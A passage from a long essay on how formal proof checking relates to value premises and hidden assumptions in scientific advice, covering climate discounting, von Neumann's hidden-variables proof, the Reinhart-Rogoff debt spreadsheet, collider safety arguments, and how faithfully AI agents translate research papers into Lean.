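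This argument needs a scale that measures how large the differences in damages are, although they write that it only requires people to be able to rank costs and to rank damages. If damages are only ranked, we can relabel the three worst cases as 100, 60 and 20 without changing their order, and moderate spending no longer looks like a bad deal. They did not formalize this argument. Assumption accounting would probably have exposed the missing premise, because no proof could get from the ranking alone to the pessimist's choice.

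Governments have to make these choices too when they set a social cost of carbon, the estimated damage in money from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the figure for emissions in 2020 at $120, $190 or $340 a tonne, using discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% respectively. The first Trump administration had used about $1 to $7, because it counted only damage inside the United States and discounted at 3% or 7%. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies responsible for the estimates. In May the White House budget office told agencies to leave the cost of emissions out of their analyses unless a law required it, which has the same effect in a cost-benefit comparison as setting the cost to zero.

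Germany's environment agency presents the ethical choice more openly. For emissions in 2024, it recommended valuing the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €300 if δ, the rate at which future welfare is discounted, is 1%, and at €880 if the welfare of future generations counts as much as our own. Britain bases its carbon values on the cost of meeting its emissions targets rather than on estimates of damage, so the value judgement is made when the targets are set.

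### Does a list of value premises help?

The philosopher Martin Carrier would approve of the German approach. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (2021), he argues that scientific advice needs social values, since they determine which questions matter, but that society should choose those values. One of his solutions is for advisers to identify the values as separate premises.

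Botta and colleagues come close to this in the 2023 study. They designed a small language for stating goals, in which the model's whole aim takes one line, `Avoid isCommitted && Avoid isDisrupted`. A politician can read this and object to it, which supports the narrowing view. It is harder to see how the line weighs the two harms. A decade scores zero if the economy is weak, if the world is committed to severe damage, or if both are true, so the model treats all three cases as equally bad.

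Jansson and colleagues criticize such prices, arguing that adding lives, money and ice sheets into one total makes a problem look simpler than it is and hides how hard it is to set the exchange rates. They would keep the objectives separate and give politicians the Pareto optimal policies, those for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Suppose one policy costs 1 and causes damage of 9, another costs 3 and causes 5, and a third costs 4 and causes 6. A computer can reject the third because the second costs less and causes less damage. Choosing between the first two requires a judgement about whether reducing the damage from 9 to 5 is worth raising the cost from 1 to 3.

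This division of labour is attractive because it requires people to agree only that less cost and less damage are better. But it may rule out very few policies. When there are many objectives, most policies are better than their rivals on at least one, so politicians still have a long list to choose from.

A list of value premises is most useful when it shows which disagreements change the decision. In the discounted version of the 2023 model, the choice between a discount rate of 0% and one of 1.4% makes no difference to what a government should do now, but the choice between 1.4% and 5.5% does. The list is less useful to people who reject the framework. Someone who thinks rich countries owe poor ones compensation for past emissions will find no parameter to change, because the model has one global decision maker and no record of who emitted what. The paper acknowledges that its goal leaves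 out fairness between generations, and quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin's phrase that such a problem "has no technical solution".

Formal methods may also give these premises more authority than they deserve. Botta and colleagues argue that climate advice, unlike engineering, cannot be tested empirically, so verified computation is the only guarantee advisers can offer. They call it "the highest standard of correctness that science can provide today". But the lack of testing leaves the premises in doubt, and the proof takes them as given. The calculation was easier to trust, since anyone can reproduce the eight-state model in a spreadsheet.

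The same paper criticises the large models used in climate economics, quoting the economist Robert Pindyck's complaint that they create "a perception of knowledge and precision that is illusory". The paper's own model is much more transparent, with twelve visible probabilities and an explanation for each. Still, it prints the value of its best seven-decade policy as 2.022874449805313, calculated from probabilities chosen to one decimal place. An official who reads that a "verified" method recommends an immediate transition could easily think that somebody has verified the recommendation. The paper says it is not recommending any climate action, and it does not study how officials respond to such results, so the size of this risk is unknown.

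Advisers could reduce it by reporting what would reverse the result. In the 2023 model, delay is better over a single decade, partly because the probability that a transition will weaken a strong economy is set at 70%. At 45%, starting the transition would be slightly better, by 0.495 to 0.491. But the model's specification requires this probability to be at least 50%, so someone who tested only permitted values would miss the reversal.

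## Three past arguments re-examined: hidden variables, public debt and collider safety

Few influential arguments have been checked with a proof assistant, but critics have found faults in many of them by other means, so we can ask which of those faults a machine check would have caught. This section compares a famous proof about quantum mechanics, a much-quoted finding on public debt and the safety case for a particle collider, because critics examined each closely enough to tell a faulty step from a doubtful premise.

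### A proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. Einstein and others suspected that further facts about a particle, called hidden variables, settle each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule them out, and physicists cited it for decades.

Quantum mechanics represents every physical quantity, such as a particle's energy, by an operator. For the spin of an electron the operators are small matrices, and the possible results of a measurement are the matrix's eigenvalues. The operators for spin along the x and z axes, and their sum, are

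```
σx = | 0  1 |     σz = | 1   0 |     σx + σz = | 1   1 |
     | 1  0 |          | 0  −1 |               | 1  −1 |
```

The matrices σx and σz each have eigenvalues +1 and −1. Their sum squares to twice the identity matrix and has eigenvalues +√2 and −√2, or about ±1.41.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out von Neumann's four premises. In slightly simplified form, they are:

- In any collection of systems, each quantity has an average result, which is not negative if the quantity cannot be negative.
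- The average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the quantities together.
- Each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator, and a function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
- A sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

Von Neumann derived a general formula for averages from these premises, which implies that no collection of systems gives a certain result for every quantity. The argument is shorter for spin. Suppose hidden variables settle every result, and consider a collection of electrons with identical hidden variables. Each quantity then has a single value throughout the collection, which is also its average. By the additivity premise, the value for σx + σz must be the sum of the values for σx and σz, which is 2, 0 or −2. But the only possible results for σx + σz are √2 and −√2, so the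 premises rule out such a collection.

Every step of the argument is valid, so a proof assistant would have accepted it. *Hidden Variables and Nonlocality in Quantum Mechanics* also describes the theorem as valid and places the flaw in the analysis connecting the theorem to hidden variables.

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, objected to the additivity premise. The premise is true of the averages that physicists measure, but von Neumann also required it of hypothetical collections in which hidden variables determine every result, where there is no reason to expect it. Measuring σx, σz and their sum requires three different magnet orientations, so physicists don't get the third result by adding the other two. Hidden variables only have to reproduce the quantum averages when we average over the hidden variables themselves.

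Bell gave a model that does this. Its hidden variable is a number λ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −½ and ½. For an electron whose spin points up along z, his formula gives these results:

| λ | Share of electrons | σz | σx | σx + σz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.354 | 14.6% | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| −0.354 to 0 | 35.4% | 1 | −1 | 1.41 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

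In every range of λ, the last number differs from the sum of the two before it, yet the averages add up exactly as quantum mechanics requires. Bell offered the model as a counterexample, not as a serious theory. It shows that for a single spin, von Neumann's conclusion does not follow without the additivity premise.

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, had made the same objection in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with additivity. Von Neumann could justify additivity for particles that share a quantum state, but not for a subset of them picked out by some undiscovered feature. Assuming it for the subset means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what he wanted to prove.

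*Grete Hermann* (2008) reports that few people paid attention to Hermann's criticism of the proof, at the time or for years afterwards. But *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) describes letters showing that Bohr and Heisenberg had read an earlier draft in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying for Bohr, conceded at once that the mathematics alone could not exclude a deterministic theory. Heisenberg later persuaded Hermann that hidden variables were unacceptable on physical grounds, so she came to accept the proof's conclusion even though she rejected the proof. In 1952 David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables. Bell's analysis came later, delayed because, according to APS Physics, somebody misfiled the manuscript.

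### A premise or a definition?

Some philosophers of physics think Bell and Hermann misread the proof. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, points out that von Neumann knew that values need not add up. His example was the energy of an electron in an atom, which is the sum of one term that depends on momentum and another that depends on position. Physicists measure the energy from the frequencies of the light the atom emits, not by measuring the two terms and adding them.

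According to Bub, von Neumann used additivity to define the sum of two quantities that cannot be measured together as the quantity whose average in every collection equals the sum of their averages. Additivity is then true by definition, and the premise that can fail is the one linking sums of quantities to sums of operators. On this reading, von Neumann proved that hidden variables must break the link between quantities and operators. Bohm's theory does break it. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle is at rest in a box, but measuring its momentum gives a nonzero result because the measurement disturbs the particle.

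Dieks agrees and adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every possible hidden-variable theory. Von Neumann's best-known sentence, that "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false", comes at the end of a passage about operators.

Mermin and Schack are not persuaded. The fourth premise already defines the sum of two quantities as the quantity corresponding to the sum of their operators. Given that definition, additivity is a real claim that a hidden-variable theory can drop without changing any prediction of quantum mechanics. They think von Neumann overlooked this. The argument continues, with *Hidden Variables (2024)* again taking von Neumann's side.

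Writing the proof in Lean would have forced von Neumann to choose a definition of the sum of physical quantities, though it would not have settled which one he meant in the original. If he had defined the sum through operators, additivity would have appeared as a hypothesis about every collection, including the hypothetical ones. If he had defined it through averages, the hypothesis would have been that the sum has the expected operator. Lean's kernel would accept either theorem, and in both a physicist could find the doubtful premise and ask why a hidden-variable theory should satisfy it. Both camps agree that such theories are possible, so their dispute is mostly about how much von Neumann understood.

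A less visible premise caused more trouble. In 1957 Andrew Gleason proved a theorem from which the same conclusion follows when additivity covers only quantities that can be measured together, provided the operators act on a space of three or more dimensions. (A single spin has two, so Bell's model survives.) Bell noticed that this argument still assumes that the result of measuring a quantity does not depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. He saw no reason to believe this either, because measuring different quantities alongside the first takes different equipment. Someone practising assumption accounting might overlook this premise and conclude only that the original objectionable one was never needed.

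Mermin and Schack remark that this premise is implicit in the notation Exp(R), which gives the average as a function of the quantity R alone. In Lean, the premise would be part of the function's type, so deleting hypotheses would not expose it. The same is true of the fixed priors in Aumann's theorem.

Bell suggested replacing these premises with a physically motivated one, that distant systems are independent of one another. *A formalization of the CHSH inequality and Tsirelson's upper-bound in Isabelle/HOL (2023)* contains a checked proof that hidden variables obeying such a condition must satisfy an inequality that quantum mechanics violates. The proof doesn't establish which of the two is correct, but Alain Aspect's laboratory experiments found the violation that quantum mechanics predicts.

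### Debt above 90% of GDP

Unlike von Neumann's derivation, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff contained an obviously faulty step. They sorted data from 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 into four groups by the ratio of public debt to annual output (GDP). They calculated average growth of about 3% to 4% a year in the three groups with lower debt, and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP.

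Politicians who wanted to cut public spending after the financial crisis quoted the paper often. The budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 cited no other evidence about the effect of high debt on growth. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the paper's figures from the published data, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet.

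Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, found that average growth in the high-debt group should have been 2.2%. They traced the difference to four causes:

- A spreadsheet formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, without explaining why.
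- They gave each country equal weight in a group, however many years it had spent there. Britain's 19 years of high debt counted as much as a single year in New Zealand.
- Someone copied New Zealand's growth in that year as −7.9% instead of −7.6%.

The spreadsheet error accounts for only part of the −0.1% figure, as Herndon and colleagues showed by calculating growth in the high-debt group under every combination of the three main causes. It still got most of the attention. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), for example, attributes the figure to a basic Excel error.

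| Applied to the high-debt group | Average growth |
|---|---|
| None (all data, every year counting equally) | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

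Each of the three main causes alone lowers the average by 0.3 points, for a total of 0.9, but the whole gap is 2.3. Most of the rest comes from combining the exclusion of years with equal weighting of countries. New Zealand had high debt in five years, over which its growth averaged 2.6%. Excluding 1946 to 1949 leaves only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year has little effect on the average when it is one of 96 years of data from various countries, but a large effect when New Zealand is one of eight equally weighted countries.

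Because the causes interact, any division of the gap among them is partly a convention. One reasonable method is to correct the three main causes one at a time, in every possible order, and average the effect of each. This attributes about 0.3 points to the spreadsheet error, 0.9 to the excluded years and 1.0 to the weighting. The copying mistake accounts for the remaining 0.1.

A proof assistant could have caught the spreadsheet error only if somebody had stated that the average must cover all 20 countries, because the formula correctly averaged the rows it listed. If the summary had also been linked to the country figures, a check would have caught the copying mistake too. Correcting both would have raised average growth in the group with debt above 90% of GDP from −0.1% to 0.3%. Growth in the group with debt between 60% and 90% would have been 3.0%, so readers would still have seen a large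 fall at the 90% line.

The larger causes were choices about which years to include and how to weight countries. Reinhart and Rogoff noted that high growth with high debt was mostly a feature of the years just after the Second World War, which might be a reason to leave those years out. But they kept the United States for 1946 to 1949, when its economy shrank in three years out of four. Giving countries equal weight is easier to defend, because growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so 19 years of British data do not contain 19 times as much information as one year from New Zealand. Herndon and colleagues accept that this could justify a weighting other than by number of years, but complain that Reinhart and Rogoff never made that argument.

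### Reinhart and Rogoff's reply

Reinhart and Rogoff answered in two *New York Times* articles and a list of corrections. Herndon and colleagues report that the pair admitted the spreadsheet error and recognized that growth does not drop sharply at any clear threshold. They defended the weighting by saying that calling it unconventional was "itself unconventional". They also said that they had always trusted the median more, which extreme years affect less, and that in public they had spoken only of a gap of about one percentage point.

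Errors in the medians weakened that defence. The published medians fell from 2.9% to 1.6% at the 90% line. Reinhart and Rogoff's own corrections, which kept equal weights but restored the missing data, raised the 1.6% to 2.5% and so cut the drop from 1.3 points to 0.4. Herndon and colleagues count every year equally and get a drop of 0.6 points. They add that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained why they kept the American post-war years but not the others.

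We can't tell from these figures what would happen if a government reduced its debt. Suppose a country owes 85 and produces 100 a year. If a recession cuts its output to 94, its debt rises from 85% to just over 90% of GDP, even though it has borrowed nothing. Recessions also reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits. Slow growth can therefore cause high debt, and the two would appear together in the data even if debt did no harm. A third factor can also cause both. In 1946, the United States had large debts because it had just fought a war, and its economy was shrinking because it was demobilizing.

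Reinhart and Rogoff organized their 2010 paper around the premise that debt affects growth, though they acknowledged in later work that causation might run the other way. Herndon and colleagues adopted the same premise for the sake of comparison, so their correction doesn't settle the direction of causation. Even in their figures, growth is one percentage point lower when debt is above 90% of GDP than when it is just below, and somebody has to judge how much of that difference debt causes.

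Formalizing the policy argument might have helped most here, because nobody can derive "cutting debt will raise growth" from a table of averages without stating a premise about causation.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started in 2008, some critics feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists considered this all but impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, though physicists published no figure.

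It is hard to be that certain of any argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall risk is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

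P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a new calculation that reduced the report's figure to one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

For the same argument, Adams's bound on uncertainty would give only an upper limit of about one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues' formula gives an estimate, but the reader must say how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails.

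To judge the chance of a flaw, they divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. In predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model consists of the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, along with decisions such as whether to include the other planets. The calculation works out the path. A theory or model can be inexact as long as it is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation,

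P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The last factor stands alone because arithmetic can be right whether or not the model is.

History has examples of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory. He based it on the rate at which the Earth loses heat, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay warms it from within. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because their model had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

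A proof assistant can remove most of the risk in C. How much this helps depends on how the chance of a flaw is divided. In the table, the reported risk is again one in a billion, and the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is one in a thousand.

| Chance of a flaw in theory or model | Chance of a calculation error | Risk before the check | Risk after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.01% | 1.0 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
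| 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
| 0.1% | 3% | 31 in a million | 1.0 in a million |

The 3% in the last row is the chance that a chain of 30 calculations would contain a mistake if each had a one in a thousand chance of containing one. The check is well worth having in that case because it cuts the risk by a factor of about thirty. But in every row the remaining risk is hundreds of times the reported one, and only a better theory, a better model or a separate argument could reduce it.

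### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on error rates in a database of biomedical papers, of which journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. For calculations, they used hospital studies, in which about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong even though lives depended on them. They guessed that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and took one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable figure. They also cited a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

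None of this measures how often risk assessments are wrong, and they found no reliable statistics that do. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, or fewer people may look for their mistakes. Retractions miss flaws that nobody notices, so the true rate is higher. But many errors don't change the conclusion, and Reinhart and Rogoff's copying mistake alone would not have changed theirs. The figures make a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw plausible for a typical paper, but they don't establish the chance for a report that many physicists have checked.

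In 1999 physicists estimated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a particle that would convert the Earth into "strange matter". Their argument took about 30 steps and relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars we can see. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this kind of reasoning. People can exist only on a planet that has survived, so we would find our own surroundings intact even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

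The collider had by then been running for five years. A machine check of the 30 steps would probably have missed the gap, because the gap concerned what the Earth's survival is evidence for. The argument was flawed, but its conclusion held up.

### If the argument fails

That outcome matters for the most uncertain number in the formula, the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. In the example, that probability was one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the overall risk would fall to 2 in a billion, and the report's figure would be nearly right. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the LHC.

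They reply that the burden of proof is on those who claim that a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the safety argument were flawed. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of destroying the Earth must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of a catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. The safety reports gave no reasons for such a low figure.

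One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism connects pencils to catastrophe, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one. This answer is sensible, but it also supports the physicists' case. A collider that reproduces collisions common in nature is more like dropping a pencil than a collider that produces new kinds of collisions is, and a reader who accepts this can reasonably choose a low value.

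They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

Their most practical advice is to use several independent arguments, as Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did for the LHC in 2008. They argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and did any damage they could. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

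If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. A proof assistant could confirm that safety follows from the premises of any one argument alone. Physicists would have to judge whether the three are independent, because a mistake about gravity at very small scales could undermine more than one.

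## Research papers formalized by AI: does the checked statement match the paper?

Nobody put the three arguments in the last section into a proof assistant. Until recently, few people would have tried, because formalizing a research paper could take weeks for someone who knew both its subject and Lean. AI agents can now do most of that work. Nikhil Garg, who studies economics and computation at Cornell Tech, describes in *EconCSLib* how OpenAI's Codex formalized 20 papers completely and four more in part. Garg wrote none of the Lean code, which had reached 986,391 lines by July 2026. Nobody will read all of that, so readers have to rely on the small part that states what each paper claims.

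### How an agent formalizes a paper

Garg gives the agent a link to a paper. The agent lists the definitions, lemmas and theorems and draws a graph of which results depend on which. It writes each statement in Lean, attempts a proof, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again, sometimes for a whole day without help. If other papers are likely to need the same concept, such as a stable matching, the agent moves the code into a shared library.

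The agent writes a short interface file for human readers, with the paper's definitions and theorem statements but no proofs. It also writes a report on any assumptions it added and any mistakes it found.

Formalizing one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. The first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000 at list prices. The work also took a lot of supervision at first. Garg sent the agent more than 2,000 prompts over six weeks. Many were just instructions to keep going, but others were questions about whether a theorem really stated the paper's claim.

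### Reading one auction paper

The verified auction program from the ForMaRE project was too slow for a large sale. In 2002 Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham studied a faster method, which ranks the bids and accepts them in order, skipping any that conflict with one already accepted. With m items for sale, the accepted bids are worth at least 1/√m of the best possible total, or a tenth for 100 items.

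The Lean code for this paper has 7,582 lines. Its interface file has 371 lines and lists 39 declarations for a person to review. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a little over three hours.

An AI judge compared the declarations with the paper and found 31 matches and 8 mismatches. The project logged all eight as "conditional boundaries", meaning they depend on conditions the code does not prove. The agent's report attributes two of these conditions to missing library code about computational complexity, which is needed for the paper's results on how hard it is to find the best allocation. It attributes seven others to the paper itself. This may be right, but no human reviewer has signed off on any of the 39 declarations.

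The 24 papers have 865 declarations to review in total, and people have reviewed 10 of them, all from one paper. At five minutes each, the rest would take about 71 hours, or less than two working weeks. That is very little time for nearly a million lines of code, as we would expect if the narrowing view is right.

Finding people who can do it is the harder problem. The reviewer marked two of those 10 declarations as uncertain because they use the library's definitions of convexity and of a global minimum, which are not in the interface file. Garg also prints the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a method that draws a random guess of each option's quality from current beliefs and picks the option with the best guess. He admits he can't easily tell whether the definition is right.

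A reader who knows Lean would notice two restrictions. The definition represents beliefs with the type `PMF`, which allows only discrete distributions and so excludes a bell curve. It also requires a fixed rule for breaking ties, which rules out tossing a coin. Someone who knows the paper would then have to decide whether either restriction matters.

### Mistakes in the original papers

Garg reports no fatal mistake in any of the papers, but the agent found several small ones. A bound in a paper on recommendations is missing a factor of 2, though the corrected bound still supports the main result. A proof about fair division uses the smallest endpoint where it needs the largest. In some papers the theorem was true but the proof was wrong, and the agent found a new proof.

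Another paper claims that giving more weight to prior expectations strictly reduces the variance of a product's rating. If every customer likes the product, or none does, the variance is already zero, so it cannot fall. The theorem needs the extra condition that the share of satisfied customers is strictly between 0 and 1.

This record is weak evidence about how many papers contain serious errors, though it seems reassuring after the Higgs theorem. Garg co-wrote 14 of the 20 fully formalized papers, and the other six are prominent and widely studied. The count also depends on the translation, because if an agent weakens a false theorem into one it can prove, nobody learns that the original was false.

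### How a proved statement can miss its target

In *AxQM*, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) formalized most of a standard quantum computing textbook as a test for AI provers. They describe several kinds of error that Lean's kernel cannot detect.

One mistake is to turn the conclusion into a definition. Suppose an exercise asks for a proof that an object starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance of ½at² in time t. The code can define "distance travelled" as ½at² and then prove that it equals ½at². A faithful version would introduce the object's position as an unknown function of time, assume that its second derivative is a and that its position and speed start at zero, and derive the formula from those assumptions. Yin and colleagues think physics is especially prone to this mistake because physicists often use the same words for an object and for the mathematics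 that models it.

Another error moves a key step into the hypotheses. Yin and colleagues found an example in an earlier set of test problems, in a task about phase estimation, a quantum algorithm that measures a number, the phase, belonging to each of certain special states. The task is to prove what the algorithm does to a combination of two such states. The formal version assumes that the algorithm gives the right result for each special state and never constructs the algorithm, so a prover only has to add two results.

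In another task, the error of a simulation should shrink in proportion to 1/m as the number of steps m grows. The formal statement requires only that for every m there is a constant K with error ≤ K/m. Because K can depend on m, a simulation whose error is always 1 satisfies the statement with K = m. The Higgs theorem had the same kind of mistake, but formalizing it in Lean exposed the mistake because Tooby-Smith had defined stability correctly. In this task the mistake is in the statement to be proved, so Lean checks the proof against the wrong statement and accepts it.

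Formalization can also reduce a physics problem to trivial algebra. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) discusses a problem about the energy of an electric charge q at distance r from a source, which students find by integrating the force from infinity. The Lean theorem states that q(φ(r) − 0) = qφ(r), where φ is the electric potential. This follows from x − 0 = x and involves no force or integral.

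Gauss's law for gravity relates the field through a closed surface to the mass inside it. Their Lean version uses three numbers, S, V₁ and V₂, without defining them as integrals or connecting them to a field or a mass. It assumes S = V₁, in place of the theorem that turns a surface integral into a volume integral, and V₁ = 4πG·V₂, in place of the equation for the field. It concludes that S = 4πG·V₂.

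### How often this happens

Meadows and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce 200 formalized university-level physics problems, all of which compile. They then classified how the Lean versions differed from the originals. A single proof can differ in several ways.

| Difference | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler objects replace the physical ones | A quantum state becomes one complex number | Over 75% of quantum mechanics proofs |
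| Abstract assumptions replace a calculation | Gauss's law, above | About 25% of all problems |
| The proof takes another route | A general fact about equal functions replaces a direct differentiation | About 33% of all problems |
| The code states a premise the text left out | A denominator is not zero | About 25% of all problems |

The last two can be harmless, and an added premise often improves on the original. But only 2% of the problems had added premises and no other difference.

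The first kind is the most serious. In one problem about an oscillator, position q and momentum p are operators that satisfy qp − pq = i, so the order of multiplication matters. The Lean version treats them as complex numbers, for which qp − pq = 0. The quantity being calculated contains the term i(qp − pq)/2, which is therefore 0 in the Lean version instead of −½. That −½ is the reason a quantum oscillator still has energy in its lowest state.

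A physics expert supervised the whole project. But the method is meant for experts who don't know Lean well, so at the final stage the expert only had to judge an AI's assessment of the code, not the code itself. The rates were also high because Mathlib lacked suitable definitions for vector calculus and the standard notation for quantum states, so the models had to improvise. The rates should be lower with newer models and libraries like the one behind AxQM.

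Mathematical papers fare much better. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI formalize 20 optimization papers, and two experts compared every statement with its source. The paper reports that 473 of 494 items were faithful, or 95.7%. The counts for individual papers add up to 473 of 497, which means 24 failures instead of 21 (494 is the number of Lean files). The failures came from seven papers, and four of these account for 21 of the 24.

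One failure involved a remark that a moving point converges to a solution if a certain function has a certain property. In Lean, the remark became "if the function has the property, then the function has the property". The proof is the single word `id`, a function that returns its input. An AI checker had approved the statement.

Lean treats all added hypotheses the same way, but reviewers may accept some and reject others. In another paper, a proof used a condition "by hypothesis" that the theorem had never stated. The agent added it to the Lean theorem, and the reviewers accepted this because the author had clearly been relying on it. They rejected a different theorem because the agent had assumed, among other things, that a speed falls to zero, which the paper proves.

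A success rate measured on one set of papers may not carry over to another. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a small study of whether published theorems are new, the first author checked seven successful AI formalizations by hand and found that all four from withdrawn articles were faithful, but none of the three from a comparison group was. The researchers had chosen their AI model for its performance on the withdrawn articles, and the comparison statements also tended to be longer.

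### Who can check the translation?

Checking that the Lean code correctly translates the paper takes someone who can read both. This is a separate task from checking a derivation or judging a premise, and neither the kernel nor an experiment can do it. The remedies try to reduce how many such readers are needed.

Garg uses AI judges. One model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. This takes little effort and catches problems, including the eight mismatches in the auction paper. But the judges run on the same system that wrote the code, so they may repeat its mistakes.

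Judges can also disagree widely. Meadows and colleagues had two models assess the same translations by GPT-5.1. One rated 76.5% as preserving the logic of the original, and the other, a much smaller model, rated only 28% that way. Both ranked GPT-5.1 above the other models tested, so judges may be better at comparing systems than at certifying a single theorem. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) limits the language model to choosing among a few Lean statements that might correspond to a paper's result. One ordinary program selects those candidates, and another checks the proofs.

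Another team independently built a library also called EconCSLib. According to Garg, experts in Lean and economics write its main definitions and statements, and AI helps with the proofs. This is slower, but a definition such as "convex" then needs careful review only once, however many papers use it. Garg's agents prefer definitions from human-curated libraries where these exist.

Yin and colleagues rely partly on reuse to test their definitions. In their library, more than a hundred textbook items depend on each of the Pauli matrices, a basic set of quantum operators. Reuse cannot test a final theorem that nothing else depends on.

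### Asking the authors

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) uses AI agents that consult a paper's author about its intended meaning while formalizing it. The agents first review the paper in ordinary mathematical language, then write the Lean code. They stop to ask the author when a statement has more than one plausible reading, or when a repair would substantially change a main result. The author answers on a web page and does not need to know Lean.

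Its developers tested it on three of their own papers. One proposes a way to estimate a treatment's effect under extreme conditions, and five of its seven results were false as printed. The main formula assumed that treated and untreated people would respond alike in extreme conditions, which the paper's stated premises do not guarantee.

The AI reviewer produced a counterexample in which a coin toss decides who is treated. W measures how extreme a person's conditions are, and it exceeds w with probability 1/w³. Without treatment, everyone's outcome is 0. With treatment, the people chosen by the coin have an outcome of W. The others would have an outcome with the same overall distribution as W, but arranged so that it is close to 1 when W is large. The two groups therefore have the same distribution of potential outcomes when W is ignored, which is all the paper's premises require.

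Among people for whom W exceeds some large threshold t, the average effect is 3/2 of t for the treated group and would be almost nothing by comparison for the others. The true average effect is therefore 3/4 of t, half the treated group's average, but the formula gives 3/2 of t because it uses only the treated group.

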